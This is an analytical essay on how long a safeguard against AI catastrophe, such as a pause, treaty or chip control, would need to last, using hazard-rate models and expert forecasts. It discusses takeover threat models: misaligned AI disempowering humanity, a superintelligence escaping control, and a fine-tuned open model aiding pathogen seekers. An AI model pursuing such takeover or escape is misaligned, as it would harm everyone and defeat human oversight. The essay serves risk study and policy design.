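# How long must a safeguard against AI catastrophe last?

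## What would block every route to AI catastrophe, and why does its lifespan matter?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a disaster that humanity would never recover from: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a future that people no longer have any say in. Most of the concern is about systems that do not exist yet, above all superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Opinions on the odds vary widely. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

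Much of the work on lowering the odds of AI catastrophe deals with one danger at a time. A few conditions would hold back all of the dangers at once, for as long as those conditions lasted. Whether such a condition would work is a separate question from how long it would have to last, which depends on how risk builds up over the years.

### The routes

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort the dangers into four kinds. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and disempower or kill everyone. The second is misuse, in which malicious or careless people cause mass harm with AI, for instance by making a biological weapon. The third is a war between great powers that AI provokes or makes worse. The fourth is lock-in, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can remove. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence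 Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a global halt to the most advanced AI development, and they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

Having several routes raises the total risk because humanity has to escape all of them. Suppose each of the four had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of escaping all four would be 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, leaving an 18.5% chance of catastrophe. Ruling out loss of control entirely would lower the total only to 14.3%.

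Real forecasts show the same effect. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of forecasters who doubted the danger how likely six bad outcomes from AI were by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group's median was 4% for widespread misery that people deliberately inflict with AI, as in a global surveillance state. It was 2.5% for similar misery that nobody intended, 1% for the loss of half the world's population, and 0.03% or less for each of three kinds of extinction. The median for at least one of the six happening was 7.6%, nearly twice the highest single median and almost exactly the sum of all six.

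The routes share a cause, highly capable AI, so they are not really independent. For given odds on each route, the overall chance of catastrophe is somewhat lower than if the routes were independent, because the bad cases overlap. Because the cause is shared, one remedy might also work against all the routes.

### One condition against all of them

A common-mode defeater, or safeguard for short, is a condition that, while it holds, blocks every route to AI catastrophe at once. It is the reverse of what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which a single event knocks out several backups meant to be independent, as when a flood disables every emergency generator in the same basement. An electrical fire in a house, for example, could start in the kettle, the heater or the wiring behind a wall, and an electrician could check each in turn. Switching off the current at the mains prevents all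 of these fires, including the ones nobody thought of, for as long as the switch stays off.

Real candidates would not block every route completely. Barnett and Scher rated four dangers under several possible futures. They rated loss of control, misuse and war all "low" under an internationally enforced halt, but "high", "high" and "mid" under light regulation much like today's. They rated the fourth danger, the lock-in of tyranny, "mid" in both futures. These ratings are the judgement of two people who want a halt, and even they do not expect it to do much about tyranny.

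The first candidate is a capability plateau, in which AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, perhaps because training data run out or present methods reach a limit. Nobody has to agree to a plateau or police it. Some of the sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed leaned towards this view in 2023, because they thought AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs. A plateau would not prevent misuse, however, if AI stalled at a level where it could already help an amateur make a pathogen.

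In a coordination regime, states agree to hold back AI development and check on one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. The coalition would also inspect computer chips and restrict some research. How much time such a regime gains depends largely on how many countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

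Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time, needs thousands of specialised chips, and their supply chain is concentrated. A chokepoint is a stage of that chain with so few firms or states that whoever controls it controls access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to track new chips, but states that hold a chokepoint could also act on their own by refusing to sell. Scher and colleagues think supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer the world waits.

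With a defensive lead, the dangerous AI exists but defenders stay ahead of it. They might have vaccines ready before anyone releases an engineered virus, or trustworthy AI systems strong enough to contain a rogue one. One of the worried participants in the 2023 study counted a version of this among the best sceptical arguments, which was that even a superintelligent AI might fail to break into military computers if many other systems, nearly as clever, had an interest in stopping it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

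### How a yearly risk adds up

Plateaus can end, governments can leave agreements, rivals can build their own chip factories, and attackers can catch up. A hazard rate helps us work out how much this matters. It is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Write *h* for the hazard rate and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance that the event happens at some point in those *n* years is therefore

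1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the accumulated risk is 9.6% after ten years, 63% after a hundred and more than 99% after five hundred. A lower rate only delays this: at 0.1% a year, the total passes one half after about 690 years. Because any constant rate above zero eventually makes the total large, the yearly risk has to keep falling fast enough if the total is to stay small forever. Over a long but limited future, the yearly risk still has to be very low. A world is in a secure state if its yearly risk is low and either stays low or keeps falling, so that the total remains small.

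The formula also applies to the safeguard. A safeguard with a 5% chance of collapsing each year will more likely than not collapse within fourteen years, and has only about a 2% chance of lasting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. A constant rate is only the simplest starting assumption, since real rates change over time. An agreement may become more stable as people get used to it, or it may weaken each year.

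### "By 2100" and "ever"

Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a safeguard, and a perfect safeguard lasts until the end of 2100 and then vanishes. Over the 74 years to 2100, the safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe from 52% to zero. Over the next thousand years, it makes almost no difference, since the chance is above 99.9% with or without it.

The point does not depend on a steady yearly risk. Suppose instead that all the danger lies in building superintelligence, which carries a 20% chance of disaster no matter when it happens. Delaying it from 2035 to 2101 lowers the risk of disaster by 2100 from 20% to zero, but the risk of disaster ever happening stays at 20%.

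Both examples assume that nobody uses the extra decades to make the later world safer, and the result depends on that assumption. If researchers learn during the delay how to build superintelligence safely, the second figure falls too. A safeguard that lasts only until something better is ready may therefore be enough.

An estimate of AI risk is therefore hard to use without a date, and many have none. The 5% median in the 2023 survey came from a question about "future AI advances", with no deadline. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two researchers with higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time horizon in the interview, so we can't infer much about the next decade from his estimate. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three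 years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his estimate is of the risk without one kind of safeguard.

A definition of catastrophe must also specify how large the disaster is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The threshold for "catastrophic" was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

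### The same people, asked about a thousand years

The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues is unusual because its participants gave forecasts for several periods, the last ending in 3023. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and two were specialists. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read, argued and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

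The two groups barely converged. On the main question, whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, the sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers then asked in which period the first of a wider set of six outcomes would occur. That set also included a halving of the population and widespread misery.

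| Period | Worried group, median | Implied risk per year | Sceptics, median | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
| None in 1,000 years | 60% | – | 70% | – |

The yearly rates, calculated by applying the formula above to the medians, are rough because group medians need not add up to 100%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods sum to almost 40%, while their 70% for "none" implies a total of 30%.

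Over the thousand years, the worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They disagreed partly about dates, but more about what counts as a catastrophe. For extinction or collapse by 2100, the worried group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of outcomes, with the deadline still at 2100, reduced the ratio to less than five. Extending the deadline then reduced it to about one and a third.

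Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that a safeguard expiring in 2100 would cover about nine tenths of the danger the worried group foresaw, but only a fifth of what the sceptics foresaw. The worried group's figure probably overstates the protection. They placed most of the risk early because they expected the technology early, with a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future. If the technology were delayed, most of the risk would presumably be delayed too. They seem to have given tiny figures for the years after 2200 because they expected the outcome, good or bad, to be settled by then.

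The sceptics' median date for the same displacement was 2450. Their answers about a pause show how a deadline can distort an estimate. If governments enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, the median sceptic would lower their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1% to 0.09%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many sceptics expected very powerful AI eventually, "just not before 2100", and that a slowdown made them more confident that it wouldn't arrive by then, which is no reason to expect a safer twenty-second century.

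These are the views of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, from the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The views are now old, and the sceptics' late dates deserve particular caution. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions from an earlier contest in 2022 against events up to mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

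*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey with a shorter horizon. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates for those dates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

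The published figures stop at 2100. In the rapid case, they imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% between 2050 and 2100. If the yearly risk fell to zero in 2101, the total risk would stay at 10%. If it stayed at 0.1% instead, a world that had avoided catastrophe until then would face a further risk of about 60% over the next nine centuries.

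## Must such a safeguard last forever, or only until something better is ready?

There are two ways to cover the centuries after 2100. A permanent safeguard covers them by itself, so it must never fail. A bridging safeguard has to hold only until the world reaches a secure state, and then it can lapse.

A permanent ban on dangerous AI also needs a different design from one meant to last only until something better is ready. A permanent ban can simply forbid things, while a temporary one has to allow the research that will make it unnecessary and give somebody the authority to lift it.

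### The case for never building superintelligence

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why people couldn't accept the human condition as it was before smarter-than-human AI became a serious prospect. H.F. imagined humans remaining the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, with AI never advancing much beyond the narrow systems that existed at the time. On this view, never inventing a hostile AI is the best protection against one.

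That argument is much weaker if research could make superintelligence safe. A stronger case for permanence rests on the claim that research can't. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would be meaningless. Aguirre says this "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. He also has some hope for AI built by quite different methods. If he is right about present methods, a ban that lasts until researchers make them safe would never end.

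Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would keep "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three or has them only in a form people can control. To enforce this, he proposes initial limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computing behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. He thinks people would lose little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. But its success on one well-defined problem is weak evidence of how much of medicine or science narrow tools could cover.

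Even Aguirre accepts that the limits could be temporary. He expects them to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and he says the plan would provide "valuable time". Later generations could still choose to build a controllable general AI, or even to let machines run the world, once they understood the technology deeply and had discussed it globally.

The forum post *Deconfusing Pauses* describes something closer to a permanent safeguard. It treats a global moratorium as a "theory of victory", meaning that the moratorium would itself count as success. The moratorium could start weak, since at first it would only need to stop AI built by today's methods. It would then have to tighten as new methods appeared, and to bind private groups as well as states.

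### The case for a way-station

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, takes the opposite view in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want). He regards both a global pause and a turn to tool AI as way-stations, which help humanity towards a full solution but are poor final destinations.

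His first reason is that permanent restraint needs permanent enforcement, which is hard to sustain and may be dangerous in itself. His second is that if safe superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, giving them up forever could also be a catastrophe. H.F. would presumably reject the second reason because it depends on how much one wants those benefits, but the first applies even to people who don't want them.

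Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt more strongly than Carlsmith does, also want to be able to end it. They say it should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", until humanity has justified confidence that it can go on without catastrophe. The halt would have to survive changes of government, so they want it to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In its *Summary* (2026) of their work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also proposes first building the ability to restrict AI, then perhaps using it for a long halt.

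A treaty with no end date can still be meant as a temporary measure. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They hope that people with enhanced intelligence could manage it safely. Other supporters of a treaty accept that it won't remain stable, because better algorithms make a dangerous secret project easier over time, but they disagree about what should come after it.

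However, a ban that can end, unlike a permanent one, requires somebody to decide when the next AI system is safe enough to build. Carlsmith thinks a regulator could do this within one country, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. It is much harder between rivals, because the reviewers might need to see each side's most valuable technical secrets, and any leak would help a covert project.

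### A race between failure and readiness

A bridging safeguard is in a race. Suppose it fails at a rate *q* per year and the secure state arrives at a rate *s* per year, and suppose that both rates are constant and independent of each other. In any short stretch of time, the chance of readiness is proportional to *s* and the chance of failure to *q*. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is readiness is therefore

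*s* / (*s* + *q*).

Suppose the failure rate is 5% a year and the readiness rate is 10% a year. On average, the safeguard would last twenty years if left to run, and the work needed to reach the secure state would take ten. The secure state comes first with probability 10/15, or two thirds.

Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if the safeguard fails early and 5% if the secure state comes first. The total risk is then

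(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 40%) ≈ 17%.

These numbers are only an illustration. If nobody does the research, *s* is zero and the full 40% returns, only later.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the result. Either doubling the speed of the work or halving the failure rate raises the chance of success from two thirds to four fifths and lowers the total risk to 12%. A safeguard that lasts a century on average gives only an even chance of success if the work also takes a century on average. For a 90% chance, the safeguard must last nine times as long as the work takes, on average.

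### What changes when the assumptions fail

Research takes a certain amount of work before it can produce the secure state, but a constant readiness rate allows that state to arrive next month, however little anyone has done. If the work takes exactly ten years, a safeguard with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting long enough, rather than the two thirds that a constant rate with a ten-year average gives. The gap widens for longer projects.

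| Time the work needs | Chance of lasting that long, at 5% failure a year | Yearly failure rate needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 77% | 2.1% |
| 10 years | 60% | 1.0% |
| 30 years | 21% | 0.35% |
| 100 years | 0.6% | 0.11% |

Nobody knows the readiness rate, and this uncertainty makes the odds worse. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 18%, if the problem is easy, or 2%, if it is hard, which still averages 10%. The secure state would come first 78% of the time in the easy case and 29% in the hard one. Because the hard case lowers the odds more than the easy case raises them, the average is 53%, well below the two thirds for a known rate of 10%. The total risk rises from 17% to about 21%.

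The speed of research and the safeguard's failure rate are probably also linked. Carlsmith worries that the secrets safety reviewers need could leak into illicit projects and shorten the pause. If doubling the speed of research also doubled the failure rate, the chance of success would stay at two thirds. But people can also use the time to strengthen the restraint, for instance by developing better ways to inspect data centres, which would lower the failure rate.

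The simple model also assumes that unfinished safety work is worth nothing. But a safeguard that fails early can still be worth having if the work done by then reduces the risk. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk left by an early failure starts at 40%, and the part above 5% shrinks by a tenth each year. An early failure would then leave an average risk of 26%, and the total risk would fall from 17% to 12%.

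A safeguard that fails early can also leave the world worse off. Bostrom warns of an overhang, in which better chips and algorithms accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If an overhang raised the risk after early failure from 40% to 60%, the total risk in the original example would be 23%, still far below the 40% without a safeguard. But if the safeguard were twice as likely to fail as to succeed, the total would be about 42%, slightly above that 40%.

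### Relays

Every available safeguard may end before the work is done, so some plans use a series of temporary safeguards, each giving time to build the next. Barnett and Scher describe a possible sequence. The United States would use its lead over foreign competitors to pause at home, then use that pause to negotiate an international one. The international pause would last months to years, giving governments time to set up the inspections and institutions for a moratorium lasting years, decades or longer. The moratorium would protect the research needed for a secure state.

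This approach is attractive because the first safeguard doesn't have to last for decades. A domestic pause could also show other governments, at some sacrifice to the United States, that it takes the danger seriously. But each safeguard must still last until the next one is ready, and the first could last only a very short time. Bostrom describes a pause that uses up a lead as self-limiting, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

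Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, according to Aguirre. If the lead lasted six months on average and a treaty took three and a half years on average to take effect, the treaty would come first only one time in eight. A crisis might make governments move much faster. If it didn't, Barnett and Scher's alternative would be a simultaneous pause with China, which skips the stage in which America pauses alone but requires more cooperation at the start.

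Every handover from one safeguard to the next adds a chance of failure. Going from a lead to a domestic pause, an international pause, a moratorium and then a secure state takes four handovers. If each has a 90% chance of going well, the chance that all four do is only 66%. At 95% each, it is 81%. Barnett and Scher's diagram of how one arrangement might lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, and they acknowledge that it leaves out "the myriad failures".

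Some of those failures would come from decisions made one leg earlier. During a short pause, dangerous knowledge or chips might spread so widely that a longer ban became unworkable, or bad rules might turn the public against a longer ban. Bostrom adds that if governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help more. Multiplying together each leg's separate chance of success may therefore make a relay look safer than it is.

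Carlsmith prefers a series of smaller steps, and thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers either solve alignment or run out of time. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and the restraint would still apply to the level after that. Regulators could adjust the standards if unapproved projects were catching up. Nobody would have to declare the whole problem solved, but many separate decisions would have to be right. If each approval carried a 1% chance of a catastrophic mistake, ten approvals would carry a total risk of almost 10%.

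### Could a ban last forever anyway?

Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to develop superintelligence. He also argues that never developing it "won't be an available option", because restraint in practice will be too imperfect. Too many groups could build dangerous AI, a new government can leave an agreement, and countries can't easily check whether others are secretly improving their algorithms. H.F. moved towards the same conclusion, adding a note in January 2024 that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

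Mathematically, a permanent ban is possible if its failure rate keeps falling fast enough. If the rate started at 5% a year and halved every decade, the ban would have about a 49% chance of lasting forever. But it is hard to find anything that would push the rate down that fast for that long.

In the comments on *Deconfusing Pauses*, one reader argued that the only ways to make a ban last were to stop scientific progress in general or to constantly watch every person and every computer. The reader thought that either would itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone disputed this in a reply, saying that a ban could last as long as the technology for enforcing it improved faster than the technology for building superintelligence. That answer is coherent, but enforcers would have to stay ahead indefinitely, because the ban would fail if a secret project got past them even once.

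Governments could make that contest less one-sided by lengthening the breakout time, the time someone who abandons the ban would need to build the forbidden AI. Barnett and Scher's discussion suggests that if the world got rid of all advanced AI chips, dangerous projects would take a long time and be very easy to detect. Such a ban would be much sturdier than one that left the chips in place and relied on promises about their use, but it would also be much harder to get anyone to agree to it.

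Bostrom has the opposite worry from Carlsmith's, that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". Whenever the date for going ahead arrived, decision-makers might think "not today" and postpone it again. A new generation of leaders could have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if several actors could build superintelligence, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion. Tight global enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue.

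*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* supports this worry by arguing that moratoriums on technologies have tended either to end quickly, like the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, or to become indefinite bans. If this rough pattern held for AI, a ban that lasted for decades and then ended on schedule would be unusual. The pattern may not hold, because, as Barnett and Scher note, the technologies in comparable cases often had modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful.

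Carlsmith's claim is therefore too strong as a prediction. A ban could become permanent, even against the wishes of the people who set it up. His argument is stronger as advice to planners, because no government can guarantee that its successors will keep a ban in force. Planners who count on permanence may have nothing ready if the ban fails, while those who prepare an exit and never need it will mostly have wasted some research. Preparing an exit could still be the worse choice if the research leaked badly enough to bring down the ban, or if Aguirre is right that nobody can control a superintelligence.

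The same objection weakens the case for a temporary safeguard that must last very long. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition controlling AI chips could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially a fair amount longer. But he thinks the difficulty of policing algorithms could make a decades-long pause fail. If alignment takes as long as Barnett and Scher fear, a temporary safeguard would face most of the obstacles that make him doubt a permanent one.

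## What would count as a secure state?

A bridging safeguard needs to lead to a secure state. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave this state its usual name, "existential security", in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He describes it as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Existential risks, in Ord's sense, are those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

According to *Existential security*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord divides the work of reaching a secure state into "preserving" humanity's potential, which means getting past the most pressing dangers, and "protecting" it, which means virtually eliminating later risks. A pause can do some of the preserving, but the protection has to continue after the pause ends.

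After that, Ord hopes for a "long reflection". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about what should follow superintelligence, describes this as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the best society would look like. Because that debate would still be unsettled, a secure state also has to leave humanity's options open. A world dictatorship that prevented every war and plague forever would not qualify, because it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

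### How low is low enough?

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post about the ethics of the far future, points out that this rate would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

Write *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on for the risk in each successive year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is

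(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…

As long as every yearly risk is below 100%, this product stays above zero only if the sum *S* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite. When the yearly risks are small, the total risk is about 1 − e^(−*S*). Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. The first century adds about 0.1 to the sum, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025, so the sum never passes 0.2. The total risk over all time is therefore about 18%.

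| Yearly risk | Total after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the century | 9.5% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 9.5% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In the middle row, the yearly risk is 0.1% in the first century, half that in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The risk keeps falling, but catastrophe is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

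Ord treats total existential risk as a budget that has to last for humanity's whole future. In his example, the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that, so humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

A constant yearly risk can also keep the total risk low if it is tiny and the future is finite. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord said that a typical species lasts about a million years. To keep the total under 10% for that long, the yearly risk could be at most about one in 10 million. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year, which is ten times too high.

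Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, sets a lower standard. Its researchers want an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. An expected time of 1,000 years, with constant risk, corresponds to the top row of the table. That could still be enough as an initial goal, provided people used the centuries to reduce the risk further.

### What could keep the risk that low?

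A reliable way to align superintelligence is the best-known candidate. In what the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the "alignment survival story", humanity survives extremely powerful AI because people succeed in aligning it with human values. For a secure state, the method would have to keep working on systems far more capable than any that researchers had tested, and every developer would have to use it every time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects "lots of stuff" to start breaking once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

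Even a perfect method would close only one of the four routes, loss of control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen also doubts that armed forces or many open-source groups will accept systems that withhold dangerous truths.

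Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. If any exist, superintelligence could find them much sooner than people would, and he thinks aligning individual systems wouldn't prevent this.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that humanity has other barriers. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, screen genetic sequences and use superintelligence to help with both. He expects these measures to work well in the short term but fears that discoveries will later come too fast for institutions to adapt.

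Alignment also doesn't settle who is in charge. The first group to control very advanced AI could gain permanent military, economic and political dominance, according to the forum post *alignment is not all you need*. If machines produced all the wealth, everyone else would have no leverage to make the group treat them well.

One reader objected in the comments that an AI aligned with human values would use its economic power for humanity's benefit. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its owner intends leaves the owner in charge. Having it serve humanity as a whole would avoid this, but somebody would first have to decide what that means, and a mistake could be permanent.

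A secure state could also rest on what Convergence Analysis calls an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It might also prevent misuse and war, so it comes closer than alignment alone to blocking every route to catastrophe. But its builders would have to get alignment right before it could protect them. They would also have to decide whether anyone could overrule it. Without an override, they might never be able to correct a mistake in its design, but a malicious or unwise person might exploit one.

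Convergence Analysis makes the wrong comparison when it argues that a leviathan isn't worth building if it is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. If failure is equally bad either way, the right comparison is between the leviathan's chance of going wrong and the moratorium's chance of failing. A leviathan with a 40% chance of going wrong would be a terrible bet, but still better than a moratorium with a 30% chance of success, which has a 70% chance of failing.

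AI could improve safety without ruling anyone. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends assistants that help leaders understand fast-moving events, and automated negotiation to help laboratories and countries cooperate. Such tools might lower the yearly risk, but they don't guarantee that it will stay low.

Defences that outpace attack would deal most directly with misuse. People would only have to delay a technology until the right protection exists, rather than give it up forever. But defenders would have to stay ahead of every future weapon, and some recipes for ruin might have no defence. It also isn't always clear in advance which technologies protect people. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection. Ord thinks that research on it could be a bad idea, because people might use the technology to steer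 an asteroid towards Earth. Strong defences against viruses and hackers might not stop a superintelligence that had escaped control, and whoever owned the best defences could dominate everyone else.

Institutions could instead learn to refuse dangerous technologies as they appear. This would require more than a ban on superintelligence, because they would also have to refuse technologies nobody has invented yet. Nielsen describes a small precedent, in which scientists publicly abandoned their work on mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. But that was a small field driven largely by curiosity, which is much easier to give up than AI. Ord said in the interview that avoiding disaster wouldn't be that hard if humanity could act as a single player. In practice, a country that holds back may fall behind others that don't.

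Strong institutions could prevent both loss of control and the misuse of new AI systems, but they would do less about the misuse of systems already in circulation. None of the four candidates rules out a lasting tyranny, and a leviathan or a global institution able to stop any project in the world could make one more likely. A secure state would therefore probably need several of the candidates together, along with firm limits on whoever runs them.

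### Why expect the risk to fall?

Many people who think existential risk is high now also expect it to become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan, and argues that its supporters haven't made a good case for it.

The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on the hypothesis. Suppose existential risk is 20% a century and an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, Thorstad's model values the cut at 16 extra centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out in a later century even if it survived this one. A bridging safeguard is likewise worth little if no secure state follows it.

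Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall inconclusive. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting together. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so acting together would raise either country's stake in human survival less than sevenfold. Space settlement would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars too. Thorstad also doubts Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will buy enough safety.

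In a later post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad writes that the hypothesis often requires the risk per century to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, then stay low without exception for a million years or more.

However, his paper sets aside the argument most relevant here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. The investment researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that quotes him, broke a strong version of this view into 18 premises. One cluster requires aligned AI to solve all the other existential risks and keep them solved. Rethink Priorities suggests that the chance that all 18 premises hold may be below 1%, though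 it doesn't defend a number for any of them. Some of the premises concern other matters, such as how high the risk is today and whether a larger future would be morally better, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of a secure state.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers another reply, that building superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity takes once, so assuming a constant yearly risk exaggerates the danger in later centuries. The post suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Its author admitted to a reader that these figures are subjective, but even a small chance greatly improves the odds of long-term survival. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls almost to zero and a 90% chance that it stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 10% chance of surviving 10,000 years, compared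 with one in 22,000 if the risk is certain to stay at 0.1%.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues similarly that a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough to make the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent strong claims about the far future, such as one in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most of them deserve a probability far below 1%. Yetter-Chappell finds a coming fall in risk much more credible than the carols. He also points out that the original paper called the case for it inconclusive, which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. He is right about that, but the two are arguing about whether reducing risk is worthwhile. A small chance of a secure state may be a good reason to work towards one, but it would be a poor reason to let a working safeguard lapse.

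### How would anyone know?

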